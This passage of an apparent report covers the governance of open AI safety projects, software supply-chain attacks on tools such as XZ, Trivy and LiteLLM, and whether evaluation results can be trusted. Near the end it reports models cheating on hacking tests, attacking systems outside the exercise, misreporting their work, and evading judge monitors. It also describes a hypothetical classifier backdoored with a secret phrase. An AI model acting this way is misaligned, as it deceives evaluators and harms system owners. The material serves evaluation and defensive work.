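On 2 September, about five weeks after the launch, NVIDIA handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many widely used open-source projects. The foundation had already announced in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that it was joining as a partner on the day of the launch. Its formal press release on 14 September described the goal as a "Shared, Open Defense Stack" (Linux Foundation, 2026).

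Vaughan-Nichols expected the move to make companies more willing to contribute code and research, because they would no longer seem to be helping an NVIDIA project. That is plausible, but it depends on the rules that replace NVIDIA's control. *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, invites companies, researchers and governments to join through the Linux Foundation's enrolment system. It doesn't set out a charter, voting rules or fees, so prospective members can't learn from it how many votes NVIDIA has or whether a university would have any.

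The Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, has published much more about how it works. It is a useful test of whether moving a project to a foundation makes that project neutral.

### Who pays and votes at the Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg as the foundation's other backers. Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications connect to outside data and tools. Although MCP is not a safety tool, its governance is unusually well documented, and Anthropic compared the Petri transfer to that donation.

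The Agentic AI Foundation charges companies different fees for different levels of influence. The fees below are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Companies that are not yet members pay up to $20,000 more.

| Membership | Fee | Influence on the governing board |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight members | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | A say in electing a shared representative |
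| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | No seat, but members can join working groups |
| Associate, for approved nonprofits, universities and governments | Free | No vote and no seat |

All eight Platinum places are taken, presumably by the three founders and five early backers. Together, these members pay $2.8 million at the listed price. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that a Shopify executive joined the board in January to represent the Gold members. The eight Platinum members could therefore outvote that representative. Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee, which reviews projects applying to join. Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon Web Services.

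By May, the foundation had 190 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). That number is good evidence of interest but not of shared power, because new members do not dilute the eight guaranteed seats. A government testing institute or safety nonprofit that joined as an Associate could attend working groups and propose new ones but not vote on the budget.

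Nalley says that the technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone observe them. In contrast, an older charter of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body, keeps board meetings closed unless the board decides otherwise, and lets member companies replace their representatives. Because governance can differ this much within the Linux Foundation, users have to read each project's rules.

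### Who steers the Model Context Protocol

The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project, including MCP, makes its own technical decisions. In its announcement of MCP's donation to the foundation, Model Context Protocol (2025) told users that "little changes", because the same maintainers would remain in charge.

Those maintainers work in a hierarchy. Ordinary maintainers look after particular areas, Core Maintainers steer the whole project, and Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by either group. The Model Context Protocol's rules give seats to individuals, not companies. According to an early governance proposal, this should prevent any one organisation from capturing the project and provide continuity when people change jobs. However, a maintainer who moves to a competitor keeps the seat, so the balance between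 companies can shift without a vote.

Employers therefore matter even though they have no formal seats. Four of the eight people in the core group, including both Lead Maintainers, work at Anthropic. The other four work at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. David Soria Parra of Anthropic was the only Lead Maintainer until April 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky, also of Anthropic, would join him. The same post welcomed the Core Maintainer from Amazon Web Services. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) had introduced the Core Maintainers from Microsoft and Google and one from Anthropic.

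If the members from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all wanted a change that Anthropic's staff opposed, they would have four of the eight votes, one short of a majority. Even if they won a fifth vote, either Lead Maintainer could veto the change.

The four could not easily abolish the veto either. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and it needs the votes of two-thirds of the core group, or six of its eight members. The leads can also appoint and remove Core Maintainers, so they could change the voters before a vote. They have to explain their decisions in public, which would make such a move embarrassing but would not prevent it.

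The donation did limit Anthropic's power in other ways. Governance changes now also need approval from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company that sets the rules for using the project's name. The project must publish its code under the Apache licence unless the Core Maintainers approve another open licence. Contributors keep the copyright in their work. Anthropic could no longer sell the whole project, as Promptfoo's owners did, or decide alone to make its next official version closed.

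There is also some evidence of real cooperation. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a shared standard that lets tools display charts, forms and other interactive content inside a chat. It combined ideas from OpenAI's software and a community project, and both companies' chatbots supported it. Nalley attributes this cooperation to neutral governance. But ChatGPT already supported MCP before the donation, and MCP Apps came out only seven weeks afterward, so the companies might well have worked together anyway.

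### Neutral between whom?

The Linux Foundation does not sell a competing AI model, so its projects have neutral stewardship in the usual sense. The main danger for MCP is that one company could design the standard to suit its own products. Several large competitors have people on the board and among the maintainers who can notice and object if that happens, even if they cannot always win.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with each other, but all three might prefer a safety test that is cheap to run and rarely delays a launch. If they controlled the test jointly, they could treat each other fairly and still make it too easy. Users, governments and independent researchers would be most likely to object, but nonprofits and governments with free membership in the Agentic AI Foundation have no vote.

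Meridian Labs may therefore be a better home for Petri than a foundation with the same fee structure, if AI developers do not provide most of Meridian's funding. Another approach is to reserve votes for organisations that do not make models. The Open Secure AI Alliance could still do this with SAFE, for example by giving independent researchers and infrastructure operators a say in which incidents need review.

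### The case for company control

Company control has advantages, including speed. Under NVIDIA, the alliance had more than 120 members and a draft reporting system within eight days of its launch. The Agentic AI Foundation's board spent part of its first three months discussing which committees it needed and how its powers differed from the technical committee's. Nalley expected that work to continue for weeks or months before the foundation took in new projects. Such negotiation may take too long for a tool that has to keep up with attackers.

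Companies also provide steady salaries. All eight members of MCP's core group work for large technology companies, and Anthropic promised to keep investing in the protocol after giving it away. A foundation can pay for conferences, legal help and servers, but if it cannot replace those engineers, their employers will still have considerable influence. Removing that influence completely could leave a fairly governed project without anyone to do the work.

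Petri, MCP and Osprey began inside single companies, which donated them once outsiders had started to depend on them or could benefit from doing so. That order makes sense because a small team with one employer can redesign an early tool without asking permission. How soon a tool needs an independent owner depends on what people do with its results. A business that runs garak on its own chatbot wants to find faults and loses little if NVIDIA owns the scanner. Petri's results may influence which company's model people trust, so it matters much more that none of those companies controls the test.

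## How users can check the code they install

A business that installs garak needs to know that its copy is the one NVIDIA, the tool's owner, meant to publish. This is hard to confirm because an attacker can tamper with garak or any of its dependencies.

Testing tools are attractive targets for this kind of attack. They have permission to run code and often hold access keys for several model providers, which a thief could use to run up large bills. At an AI company, they may also handle the answers of an unreleased model. Inspect's sandbox doesn't protect against a malicious dependency, because Inspect and the packages it loads run outside the sandbox. Strange network traffic may also attract less attention when it comes from a red-teaming tool, which is designed to send thousands of strange requests.

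### From a proposed change to an installed package

A change proposed on GitHub carries an author's name and a date, but Git, the software that records changes, accepts whatever name the author types. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), a report on an attack on the company's own software, describes changes that the attackers submitted under the names of two other GitHub users. Maintainers can guard against this by requiring authors to sign their changes with a key.

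The maintainers then review the proposal. Under a two-person rule, nobody can add code until someone else approves it. An attacker would have to fool the reviewer, control a second account, or steal the credentials of an automated account that the rule does not cover.

A build server turns the source code into a package. Anyone who controls the server can insert code that appears nowhere in the source. A reproducible build makes this detectable. The project removes everything that might vary between builds, such as timestamps, so that anyone who builds the same source gets an identical file. If an independent build differs from the published package, someone needs to find out why.

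The project can also sign the package. Traditional signing requires a maintainer to keep a private key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, instead issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes and identifies the signer, such as a maintainer's account or a particular build process. It also records each signature in a public log, where maintainers can look for signatures they did not make.

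A provenance record describes how a package was built, including the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build service. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a standard for these records. Level 2 requires the build service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing its signing keys.

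The project then uploads the package to an index such as PyPI. Many projects have done this with a token that works like a password and stays valid until someone cancels it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends Trusted Publishers instead. With this method, PyPI accepts uploads from a build process the project has named, using credentials that expire quickly.

Finally, the user installs the package. A plain `pip install` command fetches the latest version, whatever it contains. A lock file prevents unexpected changes by listing the exact version of every package and a checksum of its contents. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` does not create a proper lock file, because it records version numbers without checksums.

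| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person review | A second account approved the change | Whether the reviewer understood it, and whether the two accounts belong to different honest people |
| Reproducible build | The package matches the source | Whether the source is malicious |
| Signature | Someone with control of a key or identity signed this exact file | Whether that person is honest or a thief |
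| Provenance record | A named service built the file from named code | Whether an attacker controlled the service or wrote the code |
| Lock file with checksums | The file is the same one the user chose before | Whether that file was safe, and whether it now needs a security fix |
| Outside audit | Specialists examined a particular version | Later versions, and anything they missed |

Audits are expensive, so only some projects get them. According to OpenSSF (2026), the open-source security fund Alpha-Omega completed more than 60 audits and other engagements in 2025, and focused work on critical projects led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities. Audits are good at finding honest mistakes but are less likely to find deliberate tampering, especially if the auditor reads the public repository and the attacker has changed only the package.

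### How an attacker took over XZ Utils

The 2024 attack on XZ Utils defeated several of these checks because the attacker had become a maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of programs that compress files on many Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan won his trust.

Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. In 2022, other people began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress and demanding a new maintainer. Their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. By June 2022, Collin was describing Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". Jia Tan could add code without Collin's help by the end of that year, published a first release in March 2023 and took control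 of the project's web page in January 2024.

The attack itself began on 23 February 2024, when Jia Tan hid malicious code in files presented as test files. The project had long included damaged and unusual compressed files for testing, and its documentation explained that many of them had no readable source, so a reviewer would have had little reason to examine a few more.

The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the bundle from which Linux distributors build their packages. The archive contained an altered build script that was not in the public repository. On certain systems, the script extracted the hidden code, which had been harmless until then, and built it into a library that the remote login program loads. The attacker could then run commands on the computer without logging in.

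Andres Freund, a programmer but not a security researcher, found the backdoor because his logins had become slow. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login now took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a program that checks how software uses memory. He published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the release. Few Linux distributions had adopted the new versions by then, and most of those used them only in pre-release systems.

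Checking the signature would not have exposed the backdoor, because it would have correctly shown that an official maintainer published the file. Liguori (2024) replied to Freund within hours that the attacker clearly had access to the project's signing key, and advised people not to trust even the project's older archives.

A reproducible build would have helped only if it started from the repository. Distributors who rebuilt from the release archive would have got the same malicious library every time. They could have found the extra script by comparing the archive with the repository, but release archives routinely contain build files that are not in the repository, so a difference alone was not suspicious. One of Jia Tan's early contributions was a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

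A provenance record would have been more useful. If distributors had accepted only archives that a trusted service built directly from the repository, Jia Tan could not have added a script to the archive by hand. Jia Tan would have had to put it in the repository, where more people might have noticed it. A strict two-person rule would have made it harder still to add the script there, though Collin trusted Jia Tan and might well have approved the change.

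XZ Utils was probably not the only project that attackers approached in this way. On 15 April 2024, OpenSSF and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, issued an alert about a "credible" takeover attempt that had failed (Openwall, 2024).

An attacker could hide malicious content in an AI testing tool's data files, as happened with XZ's test files. These tools' repositories contain large datasets and deliberately strange text, such as garak's encoded instructions, so reviewers cannot read every entry and an odd-looking one may not stand out. A malicious entry would still need code to activate it, so maintainers can concentrate on the code that reads those files.

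### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

Two years later, attackers broke into Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security, and used it to reach an AI library. Many projects run Trivy automatically to look for known weaknesses in their code.

According to Aqua Security, attackers exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's build automation in late February 2026 and took an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, so the attackers could still get in.

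On 19 March, attackers published a malicious release of Trivy and changed 76 of the 77 version tags for the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that anyone with enough access can point at different code. Projects that had used the same version tag for years therefore received malicious code without changing anything. The code stole passwords and access keys and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

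The attackers copied the original authors' names, dates and messages onto the false versions. Close inspection would have revealed the forgery, because GitHub had signed the originals but not the copies, and changes supposedly made in 2021 were built on code from March 2026. Yet GitHub's website showed an "Immutable" badge next to the altered tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them afterwards. Aqua advises users to refer to a change by its full checksum, which nobody can redirect to other code.

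Aqua's team contained the attack about three hours after it began, but one component stayed exposed until the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish two more malicious versions. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that anyone who had downloaded the affected images from its registry between 19 and 23 March might have lost credentials. Aqua found no sign that the attack had reached its paid product, which receives new Trivy code only after a delay and a security review.

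LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many companies' models through a single interface, was one of the projects that ran Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, blame three weaknesses. LiteLLM's build process fetched Trivy without pinning its version. All build steps shared one environment. That environment also contained long-lived credentials for publishing packages, which a scanner did not need.

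The Trivy team published guidance for users on 20 March, so LiteLLM had about four days to replace its credentials. Dora and Berenstein (2026), in *LiteLLM supply chain compromise*, list LiteLLM's failure to do so as an avoidable mistake, but also describe the maintainers as victims of a fairly sophisticated campaign.

On 24 March, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, starting at 10:39 UTC. The packages searched for access keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. The public source code on GitHub remained clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, therefore focuses on the mismatch between source code and distributed packages, which the XZ attack also exploited.

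Callum McMahon, one of the people who reported the malware, used Anthropic's Claude to confirm it. Claude found the malicious file in a fresh download inside an isolated container and suggested whom to contact at PyPI (Willison, 2026).

### How many users the LiteLLM attack reached

LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first report. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down into stages. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

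Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. The package normally gets around 1,700 installs a minute, which would be about 258,000 in that period. PyPI therefore estimates that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the latest version. The rest were presumably pinned to an older version and so were safe.

The number of victims is harder to estimate because many downloads are repeats by automated systems, some of which hold no valuable keys. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also mentions 434,000 affected software pipelines, but an AI system wrote that summary, so the figures need independent confirmation.

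Some AI testing tools depended on LiteLLM. depscope's *garak*, a page from a third-party package index, lists it among the 58 dependencies of garak 0.14.1. The standard installation command in NVIDIA's instructions fetches the latest garak, so someone who installed the scanner while the malicious LiteLLM was available could have received that too, unless garak's version limits excluded it. The depscope page rates garak "safe to use", partly because the scanner has no known vulnerabilities, but a rating based on known problems gives no protection during the first hours of an attack.

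Giskard makes an open-source testing tool for AI applications. Dora and Berenstein, who work there, explain that the company had pinned a safe version of LiteLLM for its commercial customers, but people who installed some of its open-source packages on 24 March could have received the malicious version as a dependency. LangWatch (2026), which makes evaluation software and uses LiteLLM to run its evaluators, reports that lock files protected all of its customers. It recommended that anyone who had installed LiteLLM without a lock file that day check their systems, since many tools depend on it, including one of LangWatch's own development libraries.

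### When the attacker controls the build

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its keys, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant security team to investigate. It compared all releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the matching source code and found them clean. It then moved to a new build system with isolated steps, adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images. It released a safe new version on 30 March.

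These changes were sensible but did not stop the next attack. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM's release process on 21 October 2026 and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Customers who used the official Docker image had been safe in March, but this time the malicious version went to both PyPI and the Docker registry, so switching to the image would not have protected users.

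The March attackers bypassed LiteLLM's build process. If LiteLLM had already been publishing provenance records, their packages would have lacked them, and a user who checked would have had a reason not to install them. This check is much weaker when an attacker has compromised the build process itself, because the process may then sign malicious code.

An attack in May on packages for the programming language JavaScript showed that malicious packages can carry valid provenance records. The attackers compromised 42 packages from a project called TanStack, and their malware then spread to more than 170, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA (2026), the attackers took a genuine identity token from the build server's memory and used it to sign through Sigstore, so the records were indistinguishable from real ones.

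Some news reports took this to mean that the packages had met SLSA's level 3. According to SLSA, they had not, because the build service did not isolate builds as that level requires. The distinction is fair but not much help to users, who can verify a signature in seconds but need an audit, or trust in whoever runs the build service, to know whether it is secure internally.

### Waiting a few days before updating

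Many malicious releases are available for only a few hours, so a short delay before installing can protect users well. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases in March. It would also have blocked the malicious releases of telnyx, another package the attackers reached through Trivy. The telnyx releases were available for less than four hours.

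A three-day delay would not have helped with the XZ backdoor, which went undetected for more than a month. A delay can also leave users without an urgent security fix. Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the delay for security updates.

Cooldowns also raise a version of the volunteer's dilemma. Users who wait benefit from others who install a release immediately and report problems. If everybody waited, some attacks would take longer to discover. PyPI's security research partners reduce this problem by scanning new packages without having to use them in their own work.

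A laboratory that runs garak every week could combine these methods with little effort. It could keep a lock file, update it once a month to versions at least three days old, and run the scanner on a computer that holds no other credentials. It could also give the scanner its own access keys with a low spending limit. If a dependency turned out to be malicious, the laboratory would lose those keys and not the ones that control its cloud servers.

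### What the testing projects do

The *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, the collection of tests that runs on Inspect, allows people to use AI coding agents but requires a human to review and test the resulting code before submitting it. A language model then gives each proposal an initial review, and a reviewer from the project examines it. The guide warns that reviewers cannot find every problem.

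Inspect Evals also scans its build automation with zizmor, a tool that looks for configuration mistakes that attackers exploit. By default, the scan fails if it finds a problem of low severity or higher that the project has not explicitly waived. PyPI recommends zizmor, and LiteLLM added it only after the March attack.

Inspect Evals no longer accepts code for new evaluations into its repository. Authors list their evaluations in a register instead. This reduces the reviewers' work, but authors presumably keep control of their code, so a user who runs a registered evaluation has to trust its author as well as the project. The project no longer enforces its earlier code-quality standards for new evaluations, though it still offers them to authors for reviewing their own code.

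Inspect, garak and PyRIT are all available from PyPI, which shows whether a project used Trusted Publishing to upload a particular file. The file may also have a provenance record, which identifies the source repository, the exact version of the code and the build process. Promptfoo's main package is on npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript, which also supports provenance records. A project can publish different releases in different ways, so users should check the version they are about to install.

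A package can have a valid provenance record even if outsiders could not read its source code when it was built. The PyPI page for *TRACE v0.1*, a specification for recording what AI systems run, has a complete provenance record with an entry in Sigstore's public log. But it lists access to the source repository as "private", presumably because the developers built the package before opening the repository to the public.

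### Checking a downloaded model

Users who download an open-weight safety classifier, such as gpt-oss-safeguard or Llama Guard, have to trust a model file as well as code. Model files in the older pickle format, common in Python, can contain code that runs while the file loads. Scanners check these files for dangerous code, but an attacker can try to disguise it. The Safetensors format is safer because it stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged.

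A publisher can sign a model much as it would sign a package. The publisher computes a checksum for each file, lists the checksums in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user who repeats the calculation can detect any later change, even to a single number. This check is useful when a model passes through several websites on its way to the user, but it does not show that the publisher trained the model well or honestly.

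Users cannot learn what a model will do with a message by reading its weights. An analyst can open one of Osprey's rules and see which accounts it will label, but Llama Guard 4 has no such rules. Its weights are 12 billion numbers that all play some part in turning text into a verdict, and a single number may affect decisions about violence, privacy and elections at once.

An attacker could train a classifier to approve any message that contains a secret phrase. The classifier's file would contain only numbers, so a scanner for unsafe code would find nothing. The classifier would also do well on ordinary tests, because testers would not know to include the phrase.

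Reproducible builds are not much help for checking a model. The equivalent would be to train the model again from the same data and compare the results. Most publishers do not release all of the data, retraining a large model would be very expensive, and small differences in how computers calculate usually make the retrained model slightly different from the original. In practice, users have to rely on the publisher's reputation and their own tests.

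### Hardware evidence of what ran

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to provide evidence of which model a company used to answer a request, which a signature on a model file cannot show. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and gave it to the Linux Foundation in August 2026.

TRACE relies on processors that can isolate a program from the rest of the computer. The processor computes a checksum of the software it has loaded and signs that checksum with a key that comes from the hardware. If the computer's owner changes the software, the checksum changes too, and the owner should not be able to forge the processor's signature.

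A TRACE record combines this measurement with other information about an AI agent's work. According to *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the record includes:

- the name of the model and a checksum of its weights
- a checksum of the policy the agent had to follow, and whether the system enforced it
- the number of times the agent used a tool, and a checksum of the transcript
- a provenance record for the software
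- the verdict of a separate service that checked the hardware evidence

Records that include a checksum of a model's weights could help testers notice when a provider changes a closed model. Matching checksums on different days would be good evidence that the model had not changed. With an open-weight model, testers could also compute the checksum themselves from the published file. With a closed model, they could see only whether the recorded checksum had changed, because they have no copy of the weights.

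The evidence has limits even if the hardware works perfectly. A company could enforce a very lax policy and still receive a valid record of it. The transcript's checksum would show whether someone had altered the transcript later, but an evaluator would still need a copy to judge what the agent did. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the service that checks the evidence. Closed providers would have to choose to run their models on suitable hardware and release the records.

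TRACE's developers call version 0.1 a developer preview and warn that they may make incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which shows some interest but doesn't establish that any company relies on the records. OPAQUE has also proposed a related standard that would let model weights run only on approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

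## Whether openness makes test results more trustworthy

A laboratory can verify every package it installs and still publish a misleading score. Signatures and lock files help show that the code is what its publisher released, but not that a test measures what its authors say it measures (validity) or that someone else who ran it would get roughly the same score (repeatability).

A result can be repeatable without being valid. Suppose a hacking test should give the model a tool for searching files, but a configuration mistake disables the tool. Every laboratory that runs the test will find that every model scores zero, and these matching results will not show which models can hack. Publishing the configuration file allows anyone to find the mistake but does not guarantee that someone will check it.

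### What an outsider can check

With a complete log from Inspect, an outsider can recompute the average score, check whether the tester left out any questions, and read the answers behind a surprising result. They can also apply a different scoring rule to the saved answers without having the tested model answer again. But each log covers only one run. If a tester ran a test ten times and published only the best log, the result would be misleading even though the log was genuine.

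Version numbers help readers compare scores from different dates. Inspect Evals asks contributors to raise a test's version number whenever a change could affect its results or how people run it, and to record the change in a changelog. If one model scores 61% on version 2 and its successor scores 66% on version 3, a reader can check the changelog to see whether the maintainers corrected a scoring rule in between.

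Contributors also have to run the changed test from start to finish on a few samples (ten in the guide's example). This would catch a test that always crashes, but about 90% of the time, a random sample of ten would miss a fault that affects 1% of questions.

### Faults that users found

In their 2025 feedback to Arcadia Impact, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI described several kinds of fault in Inspect Evals. Rerunning a test would expose only some of them.

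| Fault | Effect on the score | Would a second run expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The test crashes | No score, or an incomplete one | Usually |
| The model cheats and nobody notices | Too high | Not if it cheats again |
| A tool has the wrong configuration | Usually too low | No |
| The dataset contains bad questions or answers | Too high or too low | No |
| A dependency changes how the test works | Too high or too low | Only if the second run uses another version |

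When software that a test depends on changes, a crash is the least harmful outcome because nobody mistakes it for a result. Some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0, so users knew they had a problem. Other dependency changes altered how a test worked without anyone noticing. Users can't detect such a change from the test's own version number, which stays the same because nobody has edited the test.

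Arcadia Impact says many of the faults arose because researchers wrote the tests for papers, not to decide whether a model is ready for release, and had little reason to spend weeks on quality checks after publication.

A shared collection can also spread a mistake. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, warn that wide use of Inspect Evals could carry an error or bias across the research community. If five laboratories use the same faulty scorer, their matching results amount to only one piece of evidence. An independent version of the test would be a better check, though writing one duplicates work.

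### When two scores count as the same

Inspect Evals mostly contains tests that other people designed, so its maintainers compare each new implementation with published results. In 2025 they aimed to match the original score to within 5%. Abbas and colleagues report that larger differences were fairly common because authors often don't publish exact settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

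This check is weaker than it looks. To save money, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of the questions, or as many as they could run for $100. If a model's true score is 70% and a contributor runs 100 random questions, even a perfect implementation will produce a score more than five percentage points off about a quarter of the time. An implementation can also match the published score because it has copied a bug in the original code.

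A single run can also mislead, because models may answer the same question differently each time. To decide how many repeats a test needs, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions ten times each. They then compare the average variance of a model's scores on the same question, E[σ²], with the variance of the average scores across questions, Var(x̄). The number of repeats, K, should be large enough that E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x̄). If E[σ²] is 0.09 and Var(x̄) is 0.15, one run per question is not enough. Six repeats reduce 0.09 to 0.015, a tenth of Var(x̄), and further repeats add little.

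Open logs are especially useful for comparing two models because they contain the score on every question. Suppose model A answers 350 of 500 questions correctly and model B answers 330, a lead of four percentage points for A. With only the two totals, the 95% confidence interval for the lead is about −1.8 to 9.8 points, so B might be the better model.

Now suppose the logs show that both models got the same 320 questions right and the same 140 wrong, while A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 10. For each question, the analyst subtracts B's score from A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.28, and dividing it by the square root of 500 gives a standard error of 1.25 points. The interval narrows to between 1.5 and 6.5 points, so A's lead is probably real. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method because it removes the variation caused by differences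 in question difficulty, but it requires scores for each question, which a leaderboard of averages doesn't provide.

If a developer changes or withdraws a closed model, it may become impossible to repeat a test on it, as METR found when it moved its time-horizon measurements to Inspect. The log of the original test may then be the only remaining evidence of the result.

### Models that cheat

A test also loses validity if a model can pass it without doing the task. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model the institute checked for cheating in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the testing software for the answer.

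In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. A model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed. No one could have learned about the faulty task or the model's behaviour from a score alone.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable check. Models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Readers can't verify this without the transcripts.

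### How a judge model's mistakes add up

Most organisations cannot read every transcript, so they use a judge model to flag the bad ones. Even an accurate judge produces many false alarms when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, and the judge catches 90% of the bad ones and clears 97% of the good ones. It would flag 180 bad transcripts and 294 good ones.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
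|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcripts | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Good transcripts | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 4.74% of the transcripts, more than twice the true rate, and about 62% of its flags are false.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total. Let p be the true share of bad transcripts, s the share of bad ones that the judge catches and e the share of good ones that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags f = s × p + e × (1 − p), which rearranges to:

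p = (f − e) / (s − e)

Here that is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 2%. But the answer is very sensitive to e, the share of good transcripts that the judge wrongly flags. Assuming e is 2% instead of 3% would raise the estimated share of bad transcripts to 3.1%, and assuming 4% would lower it to 0.9%.

People therefore have to measure the error rates by reading transcripts, ideally ones from the test in question. If the tester publishes them, outsiders can read the 474 flagged transcripts and find that 180 are actually bad. The judge's misses are harder to find. Only 20 of the 9,526 cleared transcripts are bad, so a random sample of 500 would contain about one. AISI tested its cheating monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, which takes less work. These may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

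Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. If a second model behaves badly in 4% of transcripts, the same judge will flag 6.48% of its transcripts. The second model behaves badly twice as often as the first, but is flagged only 37% more often. Judge errors can even reverse the ranking. If the better model's style leads the judge to wrongly flag 5% of its good transcripts, the judge will flag 6.7% of that model's transcripts in total. This is a good reason to publish transcripts for every model in a ranking, not just the striking examples.

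### Searching for four incidents

Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem in 2026, when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI agent first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which the company disclosed on 30 July. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

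Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Even a reviewer that wrongly flagged only one harmless transcript in 100,000 would raise about 92 false alarms among those 9.2 million. Outsiders cannot estimate how many cases the search missed unless they can sample the transcripts.

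Anthropic had to collect those transcripts for METR, and doing so revealed the fourth incident before METR had read them. A company that expects outsiders to check its records has a reason to put them in order first.

Access to transcripts helps only if people read them closely. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026), whose group is developing a benchmark for cheating, describes skimming the runs in which a grader had marked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as cheating. The grader seemed mistaken until a closer reading showed that it was right. The numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences mattered. Overruling the grader after a quick reading would have made the result less accurate.

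### Models that have seen the questions

Publishing a test can also make its scores less reliable. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a public test and its answers. Researchers call this contamination. If a model can solve 60% of the questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 68%: 20% from memory, plus 60% of the remaining 80%.

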